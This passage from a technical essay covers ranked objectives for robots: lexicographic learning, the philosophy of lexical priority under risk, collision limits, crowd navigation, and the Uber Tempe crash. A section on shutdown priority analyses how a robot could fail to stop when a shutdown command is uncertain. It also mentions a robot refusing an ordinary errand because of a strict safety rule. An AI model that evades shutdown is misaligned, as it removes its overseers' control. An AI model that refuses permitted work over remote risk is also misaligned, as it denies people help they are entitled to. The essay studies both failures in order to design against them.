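The second type adjusts a policy directly, with fast updates for the first objective and progressively slower ones for the lower objectives. It penalises any loss on the higher objectives beyond a small tolerance. In effect, it uses a weighted sum whose weights change during training, much as the weights in Lexicographic Descent change during a search.

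Skalse and colleagues proved that the first type converges to a policy that follows the ranking strictly. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be greater than zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", because a designer generally can't know that difference in advance. Taken literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, the only cases in which a strict ordering uses its lower ranks. However, the proof appears to require only that the tolerance be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference.

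Here the tolerance is instead meant to absorb errors in the estimates, so that two equally good actions still count as tied while the agent is learning. If the tolerance shrinks too quickly during training, a small error may lead the agent to permanently discard one of them.

Even if the tolerance is too large for the proof to apply, the final policy loses at most *τ*/(1 − *γ*) on each of the first two objectives, compared with a policy that follows the ranking strictly. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is a loss of up to 10. Losses on the third and lower objectives have no such limit. A larger tolerance may keep an action that a strict ordering would have discarded, and if the robot then chooses that action for its value on the second objective, it can be arbitrarily bad for the third. A robot that ranked safety, ethics and its task in that order would therefore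 have a limit on its losses in safety and ethics, but not on its task. Its policy might also never settle if the gap between two actions exactly equalled the tolerance.

### Three tests of ranked learning

Skalse and colleagues tested their ranked algorithms, which had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. They compared these with three other algorithms that limit the cost or its probability, and ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments.

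In the first environment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and received a penalty whenever the cart left a safe region. All the ranked algorithms learned fairly safe behaviour. The one based on *Q*-values also earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignored safety, while the two that adjusted the policy directly were more cautious and earned less.

In the second, the agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The algorithm based on *Q*-values was the safest but never earned any reward. A strict ordering can stop a robot from setting out if every route carries some risk. The ranked algorithms that adjusted the policy directly were about as safe as two of their competitors and earned the most reward.

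In the third, a car had to cross a junction in dense traffic. It received a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Under every algorithm, the car collided about as often as one that acted at random, but it still learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms "fail gracefully" because they improve the second objective when the first is too difficult.

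A self-driving car may learn to reach its destination before it learns to avoid collisions. If it can't yet tell which actions are safer, its safety estimates for them may all fall within the tolerance, and it will then choose among them based on the task. The algorithm treats a tie due to ignorance the same way as a tie between equally safe actions. A designer should therefore check how well the robot has learned its first objective before letting it use the second to choose actions. The guarantees also cover only the final policy, so the robot may do harm while it learns.

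### The assumption a ranking gives up

Wanting to avoid a risk no matter what else is lost can look irrational. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies exactly what this preference violates. The paper starts from expected utility theory, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with their probabilities.

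- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* is at least as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- **Continuity:** if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* is at least as good as *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

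Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are equivalent to maximising the average of a single number. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences without continuity are equivalent to giving each outcome a list of numbers and comparing the averages lexicographically. A strict ranking therefore has to give up continuity but can keep the other three axioms.

Suppose the robot can bring tea in 2 minutes, at some risk of injuring the toddler in the hall, or in 9 minutes at no risk. Under a strict ranking, the fast delivery is better if its risk is zero and worse if its risk is above zero, however small. Continuity requires some level of risk at which the two are equally good, but a strict ranking has none.

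Shakerinava and colleagues turn this into an axiom called Safety First, which says that any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any safe lottery. Combined with the other axioms and continuity among the safe outcomes, it gives a two-level ranking. The robot first compares actions by the probability of staying safe, then by the expected utility if it does. To extend the result to sequences of decisions, they also assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future.

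In a finite lexicographic decision process with discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. A process with constraints on its expected totals may have no such policy, because it violates the independence axiom as well as continuity. This explains the random choice between the safe and fast routes. Measuring a tolerance from the starting state turns a strict ranking into a series of constraints.

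The tolerances for single choices have similar drawbacks. The pairwise rule violates transitivity, which is why it produced a cycle. Keeping every option within 1 of the best doesn't correspond to any fixed preference, since the choice between b and c depends on whether a is available. Bins violate independence if the robot applies them to average harm. For example, harms of 0.9 and 0.1 both fall into the first bin, so the robot prefers the action with a harm of 0.9 if its cost is lower. If each action had a 50% chance of leading instead to the same accident, with a harm of 1.5, the average harms would be 1.2 and 0.8. These fall into different bins, so the preference would reverse.

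A strict ranking is therefore more consistent than any of these remedies, but it can still be the wrong choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that it suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. The robot that destroys itself to reduce a person's danger by 0.1 points is a good test of whether a ranking is suitable. A designer who objects only because the simulator can't measure 0.1 reliably needs a tolerance about as large as the measurement error. A designer who would still object with a perfect simulator is willing to accept some danger to the person to save the robot, and a weighted sum would express that trade-off more explicitly than a ranking with a wide tolerance.

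## Ranking harms that are only probable

Almost everything a robot does near people carries some risk, and two actions are almost never equally risky. If a robot ranks safety strictly first, it therefore takes the least risky action, and other considerations almost never affect its choice. A tolerance lets the robot treat nearly equal risks as equal, but it doesn't settle how small a risk must be before the robot may ignore it.

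Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority. One duty has lexical priority over another if no number of breaches of the second can outweigh a single breach of the first. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that preserving life has this priority over preventing headaches. He gives each outcome two numbers, so that a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1), and averages them by probability. Suppose that driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and leaving the friend with a headache scores (0, −1). The second numbers matter only if the first are equal. The drive has the lower first number, so the driver must stay at home, and would have to even if a million friends had headaches.

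The ordering does handle some risks well. Smith imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs for a fatal disease. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and the ordering selects the safest one. If the doctor instead treated a death as infinitely bad, all three drugs would count as equally bad, because any fraction of infinity is infinite.

### Three answers to a small risk

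Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three positions on an act that has a probability *p* of breaking an absolute rule:

- **Zero tolerance:** the rule forbids the act if *p* is above 0.
- **Maximal tolerance:** the rule forbids the act only if *p* is 1.
- **Threshold:** the rule forbids the act if *p* is above some value *t* between 0 and 1.

Under zero tolerance, a rule forbids any action that might violate it, which rules out nearly everything. Huemer points out that any act might break a promise one has forgotten making. Similarly, a robot under a zero-tolerance rule against injuring people could not stand still, since somebody might trip over it. Under maximal tolerance, the rule forbids only actions that are certain to injure someone. Hardly any harm is certain in advance, so the robot could do almost anything.

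The remaining option is the threshold, which is how most people would try to repair the rule. Jackson and Smith raised the best-known objection to it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman's moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing anyone who poses a threat innocently. The marksman can't be sure whether either skier knows about the danger.

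Suppose the threshold is 1% and each skier has an independent 0.8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one alone, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%.

Huemer argues that this violates a plausible principle. If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it should be right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire defuses the bomb but cutting both sets it off. The principle does apply to the skiers, because shooting one has no effect on the other.

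The same problem can arise when the highest-ranked duty requires action. Suppose a rescue robot must drop its other work for any search with more than a 1% chance of finding a survivor. If two rooms have a 0.8% chance each, the robot would have to search them only if it treats them as a single search.

### Replies that keep the threshold

One reply applies the threshold to whole sequences of acts, so that shooting the first skier leaves little allowable risk for shooting the second. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, with an absolute rule against punishing the innocent. Suppose the threshold is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Even with such extreme caution, the total risk passes 1% after about a thousand convictions, and the courts of a large country would have to stop convicting people.

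It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If each jury had to count the risks that all other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every trial in the country. If jurors counted only their own past verdicts, the new verdict could depend on how often they had served before.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the threshold view can avoid the dilemma if the rule rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 0.8% risk he faces, but not to the risk the other faces. Both shots are therefore allowed, separately and together.

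This works for the skiers, but Huemer finds two difficulties with limits on the risk to each person. Two acts that each expose the same person to a 0.8% risk still combine into a forbidden one. The limit also permits terrible acts if they spread the risk widely. Suppose a soldier can end a war by any of three tactics, all of which would save many more lives than they cost, and no individual may face a risk of wrongful death above 10%:

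| Tactic | Risk to each person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot one person who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Allowed |

A limit on the risk to each person is still worth having, because it prevents a designer from protecting many people by putting one person in great danger. But the robot also needs a limit on total harm.

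In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney instead defends applying the threshold to each choice and argues for where it should be set. In his example, someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house could go to a big game instead. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any displeasure. If there was no promise, the game is the better choice because it is more fun than painting.

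Suppose there is a 50% chance that a promise was made. Painting then has a 50% chance of the best outcome, keeping a promise, while the game has a 50% chance of the worst, breaking one. For any level of goodness, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach that level or better. Painting therefore stochastically dominates the game, and Tarsney argues that choosing a dominated option is irrational. If the chance of a promise is only 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon, compared with 49% for painting, so neither option dominates.

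This gives the threshold a principled basis, but 50% is far too high for serious harm. Tarsney finds it implausible that a judge could disregard a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He treats the result as a minimum level of caution that other principles may add to.

To deal with the skiers, Tarsney proposes that the threshold applies only to single choices, and that a combination of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. This creates a problem when the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney counts that shot as two choices if the marksman could also shoot the skiers separately, so it is permissible. If one bullet for both is the only option, the shot is a single choice and is impermissible because of the 1.6% risk. Whether the same shot is permissible therefore depends on whether the marksman had other shots available.

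Tarsney accepts that this is a real drawback but argues that every absolutist must accept a similar one. An agent who takes a thousand separate 1% risks of killing an innocent person, each to save ten others, has a 99.996% chance of killing at least one. It is hard to see why it should matter whether she takes those risks over a lifetime or by pressing one button. For robots the difficulty is practical, because engineers decide how many choices a movement contains. A planner that commits to a ten-second path makes one choice, while a controller that chooses again every tenth of a second makes a hundred, even if the robot moves the same way.

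### Ignoring the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance if it draws more on decision theory. As Smith explains the proposal, the agent ignores any outcome whose probability is below a very low threshold, then applies the strict ordering to the rest. The drive to the pharmacy becomes acceptable, while a known death still outranks any number of headaches.

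The result of applying a threshold depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Take a version of Smith's example with 100 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and a threshold of 1 in 50 million. If "a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10 million, so the agent must consider it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the agent may ignore all ten. Dividing the harmless pills in the same way puts every outcome below the threshold and leaves nothing to compare. Lee-Stronach prevents this by measuring each probability relative to that of the most likely outcome, but Smith shows that finer divisions can still change the result.

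A risk can also be divided over time. In another of Smith's examples, someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility has an 80% chance of infection. Spread evenly over 3,600 seconds, that is about 0.02% per second. Anyone who ignored a risk of that size each second would end up ignoring the whole 80% risk.

Smith decides which risks to ignore by how abnormal they are, meaning how much explanation they would require if they happened. Infection in an unprotected visitor needs no special explanation, whether it occurs within the hour or within one particular second, so dividing the hour into seconds does not make the risk ignorable. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining. The agent sets aside the abnormal outcomes and weighs the rest by their probability.

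This removes the problem of division but creates another for robots. Picking the one poisoned pill out of 100 million at random needs no special explanation, so the robot could never ignore that risk, even though brake failure might be much more likely. Robots can also estimate frequencies from data more easily than they can judge what needs a special explanation.

Huemer gives up strict priority. If a certain breach counts against an action with weight *W*, a breach with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*. Two small risks then weigh about twice as much as one, and no act becomes forbidden at a threshold. But because this is a weighted sum, a large enough benefit can justify any harm. This is the easiest of these repairs to apply consistently, but designers can use it only if they are willing to specify how much benefit would justify an injury.

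### How often a robot may use up its limit

Robot planners usually express the threshold as a chance constraint:

choose the plan with the lowest task cost for which P(collision) ≤ *ε*,

where P(collision) is the estimated probability of a collision and *ε* is the limit. Below the limit, safety no longer affects the choice. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the robot will take a path with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 over a safe path that takes a second longer.

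The number means little until the designer says what it covers. Suppose *ε* is one in a million for each decision cycle, the robot decides ten times a second, and it uses its full allowance every time:

| Period | Decision cycles | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1 | 0.0001% |
| One hour | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| An eight-hour shift | 288,000 | 25% |
| Ten robots for one shift | 2,880,000 | 94% |

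These figures treat the cycles as independent. In practice, the risks in neighbouring cycles overlap, and a robot in an empty corridor uses almost none of its allowance, so the real totals should be lower. The skiers' problem remains, because a robot can stay within its limit in every cycle and still exceed any reasonable limit for the whole day.

Working backwards from an acceptable risk per shift to *ε* is also difficult. To keep the risk for all ten robots below 1% per shift, *ε* would have to be about 3.5 in a billion per cycle. Confirming this by random simulation would take around 860 million runs without a collision for every decision, whereas the e-puck's consequence engine managed 30 simulations every half second. Planners therefore calculate these probabilities from assumed error distributions, and their accuracy depends on the assumptions about very rare errors.

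A limit on the risk per encounter can leave some people facing much more risk than others. If *ε* is 1 in 100,000 each time the robot passes someone, a visitor who meets it once faces a risk of 0.001%, while a nurse who passes it 50 times a day for 200 days could face up to 9.5%. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's concern for each individual suggests limiting the most exposed person's risk over a year. The war example suggests also limiting the expected number of injuries across the whole fleet. Designers could then derive *ε* from whichever limit is stricter.

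### When every path looks unsafe

A low limit can stop a robot in a crowd. Suppose the error in a pedestrian's predicted position grows by half a metre per second in each direction. One second ahead, she could be anywhere in a strip 1 m wide. Three seconds ahead, the strip is 3 m wide and fills a hospital corridor. With several people approaching, every path soon exceeds the limit and the robot stays where it is, although a person would have walked through easily. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. It differs from the deadlock behind a pillar, which can occur without any uncertainty.

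Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movements more accurately would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. If four people are walking side by side down a narrow corridor, even a perfect forecast that ignores the robot leaves no gap for it. Pedestrians get past one another because each makes a little room, so the robot's predictions have to include how people will react to it.

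Their model gives every walker, including the robot, a range of possible paths with probabilities. It then scores each combination of paths:

probability of the combination ∝ (product of the probabilities of the separate paths) × (product of the interaction factors for each pair).

The interaction factor for a pair is close to 1 if the two paths stay apart and falls towards 0 if they come too close at the same moment. Combinations in which both walkers move aside slightly therefore score well. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own path in it.

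In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested an extended version in 488 runs among real people. At densities near 0.8 people per square metre, the robot did about as well as one under human remote control. A planner without the model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version.

Later work gives less reason to expect that better prediction will steadily improve navigation. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a learned prediction model on a real robot. The model predicted people's movements well, but the robot navigated no better with it than when it assumed that everyone would continue at a constant velocity.

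When a robot counts on people to make way, it also estimates a lower risk for its path, so it relies partly on pedestrians to keep themselves safe. Most adults can do this, but a toddler or someone looking at a phone may not. A robot that applies the same interaction factor to everyone will underestimate the risk to the people who most need protection.

### Limiting which risks count

Responsibility-sensitive safety handles uncertainty by listing the behaviour that a car must be prepared for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that no car can guarantee absolute safety, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape another that swerves into it, so they instead require that the car never cause a collision.

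For a car following another, the minimum distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative.

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*.
- *b* is the braking that the rear car will then apply at least.
- *B* is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

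Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

The formula contains no probabilities, so there is no *ε* to add up over a day. Within the model, a car that keeps the required distance will never hit the one in front. The uncertainty is now in the assumptions. If the designer assumes the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the required distance falls to 32 m. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car needs 65.4 m and will crash even though it followed the rule. Under the model, the rear car would not be responsible, because the front car stopped harder than *B* allows.

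This resembles Martin Smith's distinction between normal and abnormal outcomes, and it likewise gives the same verdict when the journey is divided into shorter steps. But passengers can be hurt in a crash that is not their car's fault. A rule based on responsibility is a good minimum, and a planner should also avoid other dangers when it can. Otherwise it could behave like the car in Censi and colleagues' simulation, which took a harder impact to avoid blame.

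Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) designed a planner that also considers how risk is shared. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, they define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. The planner combines five principles: minimising total risk, prioritising the person worst off, treating people equally, accounting for responsibility, and keeping risk below a maximum acceptable level. The responsibility principle reduces the weight of risks that other road users bring on themselves.

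These principles can conflict. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 3 units and a pedestrian to none, while another exposes each of them to 2. The first path has the lower total, 3 instead of 4, but the second is better for the person worst off and treats the two equally. The planner settles such conflicts with weights, so only the maximum has strict priority. Geisslinger and colleagues examined the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Such simulations can show how the weights shift risk between people, but not which weights are right. The maximum also has the same gap as *ε*, because it applies to each planned path and the car gets a new allowance whenever it plans again.

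### Strict priority for a shutdown command

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that one instruction does deserve strict priority, the command to shut down. They say a robot, their term for any AI system, should never block a shutdown its user has ordered or cause one its user hasn't ordered, and should otherwise do its tasks well.

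A large but finite bonus for compliance isn't reliable, because enough unfinished tasks would outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the robot couldn't rank doing a task well above doing it badly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each action two scores. The first is 1 if the robot's state matches the command and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures how well the robot does the task. The robot compares actions by the first score and uses the second only to break ties.

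Strict priority still lets the robot act because actions often tie on the first number. When the user wants the robot to stay on, every action that keeps it on scores exactly 1, so the robot chooses among them based on the task. A rule against killing doesn't produce such ties. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with "do not kill" as its top priority might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident.

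They defend giving shutdown strict priority under certain conditions. The instruction must be clear, the robot's preference for being on or off must depend on the current command, and the surroundings must be able to cope with the shutdown, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot or the system can enter a fail-safe state. They consider strict priority for vaguer rules much harder but still possible, if similar arrangements can handle the consequences.

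Much of the argument depends on the command being clear. Their model lets noise affect the task score but not the score for obeying the command. Suppose a robot in a noisy factory thinks there is a 40% chance that someone shouted "stop". Its expected score for obedience is 0.4 if it shuts down and 0.6 if it continues, so it continues, whatever its task is worth. This scoring sets a threshold of 50%, the same figure Tarsney reached for promises. To make the robot stop at any probability above 10%, a designer would have to count a missed command as nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

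A physical stop button largely avoids this uncertainty, but the robot still needs a safe state to stop in. A humanoid that falls when it loses power could injure someone even when the command to shut down is clear.

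## Deadlines, dithering and unstable perception

Even a robot with the right ranking can act wrongly if it finishes its calculation too late. Suppose a controller solves five ranks one at a time, taking 15 ms for each, but the motors need a new command every 50 ms. Solving all five would take 75 ms, so at the deadline the controller has solved only the first three and is a third of the way through the fourth.

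### Using a half-finished answer

The robot should send the command it has after the third rank. Repeating its last command would take no account of anyone who has stepped out since, and the full answer would arrive 25 ms late. Each step of rank-by-rank solving only discards commands, so this command is already as good on the first three ranks as the finished answer would be. If those ranks cover collisions, distance from people and traffic rules, the robot loses only some progress or comfort.

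A solver that minimises an ordinary weighted sum offers no such assurance, because it may have improved comfort before it dealt with a collision. The combined score that Halder and colleagues use is safer to interrupt. Their solver runs for 20 rounds and keeps the lowest-scoring plan from any round. The score follows the ranking, so a solver that stopped early would still have the best-ranked plan it had tried, though that plan might include a collision. In 10,000 small test problems, returning the lowest-scoring plan instead of the last round's result gave a better answer in 3.9% of cases and never a worse one.

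If the controller runs out of time at the same point in every cycle, the fourth and fifth ranks never take effect, and the robot stays safe but makes no progress on its task. Starting each search from the previous solution can help, as can solving the lower ranks less often. If time runs out before the controller finishes the first rank, the robot has no usable answer and needs a fallback.

Recent systems have little time to spare. The wheeled arm that Du and colleagues tested in 2026 spent almost two-thirds of each cycle computing. Halder's simulated car needs a plan every 200 ms, but computing one took 377 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 44 ms. Average times also understate the problem, because even the slowest cycle has to meet the deadline. Checking for collisions takes a separate calculation for each obstacle, so the slowest cycles are likely to come in crowded scenes.

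### Two equally urgent rescues

A faster computer doesn't help a robot that keeps reversing its choice. The e-puck did this in the 14 of 33 runs in which it saved neither of two others. Suppose a robot is midway between two people who will each fall into a hole in 6 seconds, and it needs 4 seconds to reach either of them, which leaves 2 seconds to spare. Moving towards one person for half a second and then returning to the middle uses 1 second, so after three such detours it can't reach anyone in time.

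*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a similar failure, which it calls paralysis, and lists several possible causes. The robot's map may switch back and forth between two interpretations, its safety margins may rule out both first steps, or its long-range and short-range planners may disagree. It may also replan every cycle with no rule that makes it finish a step. Nallur describes how a consequence engine's own interventions can produce the same effect. If the world changes while the robot is pursuing a goal that the engine created, the engine can create a newer goal that takes precedence, and this can happen repeatedly.

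One remedy is hysteresis, which means that the robot switches only if the new option is better by a set margin. If *a* is the current option, *b* is the alternative, *h* is the expected harm and *m* is the margin, the robot switches when

*h*(*b*) < *h*(*a*) − *m*.

Suppose two patients in rooms at opposite ends of a corridor call for help. Every half second, a hospital robot estimates how much harm would result from going to each room first. After 1.5 seconds, a nurse is about to reach room 1.

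| Time | Harm if room 1 first | Harm if room 2 first | Choice without a margin | Choice with a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 | 5.1 | Room 1 | Room 1 |
| 0.5 s | 5.1 | 5.0 | Room 2 | Room 1 |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 | 5.1 | Room 1 | Room 1 |
| 1.5 s | 5.3 | 5.0 | Room 2 | Room 1 |
| 2.0 s | 5.6 | 5.0 | Room 2 | Room 2 |

The margin prevents the early reversals, which were only noise, but it also delays the useful switch by half a second. A margin of 0.25 would have ignored the noise and switched at 1.5 seconds. Designers should therefore measure how much the scores fluctuate when nothing is happening and set the margin slightly above that. A margin on a safety score also means that the robot accepts up to that much extra harm to avoid changing course.

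A stronger remedy is to commit the robot to its choice for a fixed time or until it has finished. This would have suited the e-puck. But a committed robot may keep heading towards a person who has already stepped back from the hole unaided. In the example with two holes, it can still reach the other person only if it turns round within the first second. A sensible rule is to drop the commitment as soon as the rescue becomes unnecessary or impossible, or a more serious danger appears.

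Both remedies favour whatever the robot is already doing, which is a problem if it is standing still. The grid in *The Irrational Machine* has two possible first steps of nearly equal cost and a small penalty for changing velocity. This penalty discourages a moving robot from turning back, but also a stationary one from setting off. The designer can avoid this by applying the margin only between rescues, so that waiting gets no advantage.

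### When the ranking itself changes

Some robots change their ranking with the situation, which can make them move abruptly. The robot between Anna and Ben, who are 3 m apart, should be 2 m from Anna if her safety distance ranks first and 1 m from her if Ben's does. If the order reverses from one 50 ms cycle to the next, the robot's target position jumps by 1 m. Reaching it within one cycle would require a speed of 20 m/s, so the motors hit their limits and the robot lurches.

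Spreading the change over one second reduces the speed to 1 m/s, but during that second the robot passes through positions it would not choose under either ranking, such as 1.5 m from each person. A gradual change does little harm when two task objectives swap ranks, but it is a bad idea when a safety rule moves to first place because someone has just stepped in front of the robot. Designers can make changes among the lower ranks gradual and apply safety rules immediately, as long as the robot can brake hard without falling over or dropping its load.

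### Keeping a permitted action available

An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state in which every action breaks one. Suppose a driverless car's rules allow it to enter a junction on a green light, even when traffic is queuing on the far side. When the light changes, the car is stuck in the middle, where staying blocks the crossing traffic and moving forward hits the queue.

A planner is recursively feasible if, whenever it has a permitted plan, following the first step leaves it with a permitted plan in the next cycle. The usual way to secure this is to require every plan to end in a state that the robot can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still in front of the junction. Suppose a plan has five steps:

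1. The planner finds five permitted steps that end with the car stopped in a permitted place.
2. The car carries out the first step, which leaves four.
3. Adding "stay stopped" to those four makes a permitted five-step plan again.

The same argument applies in every later cycle, so the car always has a permitted plan, even if the planner never finds a better one. If a new plan isn't ready by the deadline, the car can carry out the next step of the old one.

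The argument depends on the predictions being right. In one scene that Halder and colleagues simulated, the car was about to turn left at a junction where another driver was waiting. Their planner assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, so it predicted that the waiting driver would stay put. Less than a second later, the driver pulled out and the car had to brake hard, but it could still stop in time to avoid a collision. To guarantee a permitted plan, the planner would have had to allow for the driver pulling out at any moment.

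Planning far enough ahead also takes time. Halder's planner plans 3 seconds ahead, and its computing time grows in proportion to that horizon. Reducing the computing time from 377 ms to about 200 ms would mean shortening the horizon to around 1.6 seconds. But a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop when braking at 8 m/s², the planner's limit. A 1.6-second plan would end with the car still moving at about 7 m/s, so it could not show that the car could stop safely.

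Controllers that allow slack can hide this problem. They always return a command, even when the best one available badly breaks the first-ranked rule, so the designer gets no sign that an earlier move caused the violation. Requiring every plan to end in a state that is safe under the highest-ranked rules prevents this, but it makes the robot wait more. A car under this requirement stays out of a junction until there is room beyond it, and a robot in a crowd may find nowhere to stop for long without blocking someone.

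### The collision in Tempe

Deadlines, margins and safe final states don't help if the robot misjudges what is in front of it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) and first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

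| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
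| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software predicted movement partly from an object's assumed goal, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The sensors had tracked her moving steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software kept restarting its predictions, much as the e-puck kept restarting its choice.

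At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer around the supposedly stationary object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then began a one-second delay called action suppression. It withheld emergency braking during the delay so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

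After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. It could no longer avoid the woman, so it chose the gentle option 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 mph. It had lost some speed by then, mostly because it was slowing for a planned right turn. The rule gave no weight to reducing the speed of a collision, even though being hit at 39 mph is more dangerous than being hit at 20.

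The delay was a bad decision, but removing it alone would not have prevented the crash. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when it recognised the emergency. If it had begun braking then, but increased the braking no faster than 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at just over 30 mph. The car could have stopped in time if it had predicted earlier that she would keep crossing. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was more than 45 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within its own braking limits.

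The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which had been streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's poor oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

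### Why false alarms weaken a safety rule

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist. False alarms can be a real problem even when the detector is rarely wrong. If a detector makes ten checks a second and reports a false emergency once in a million checks, one car would brake hard for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 40 cars, the number Uber kept in Tempe, would do so about every 42 minutes if all of them were on the road.

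Unnecessary hard braking makes rear-end crashes more likely. In the 18 months before the collision, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute those 25 crashes to false alarms.

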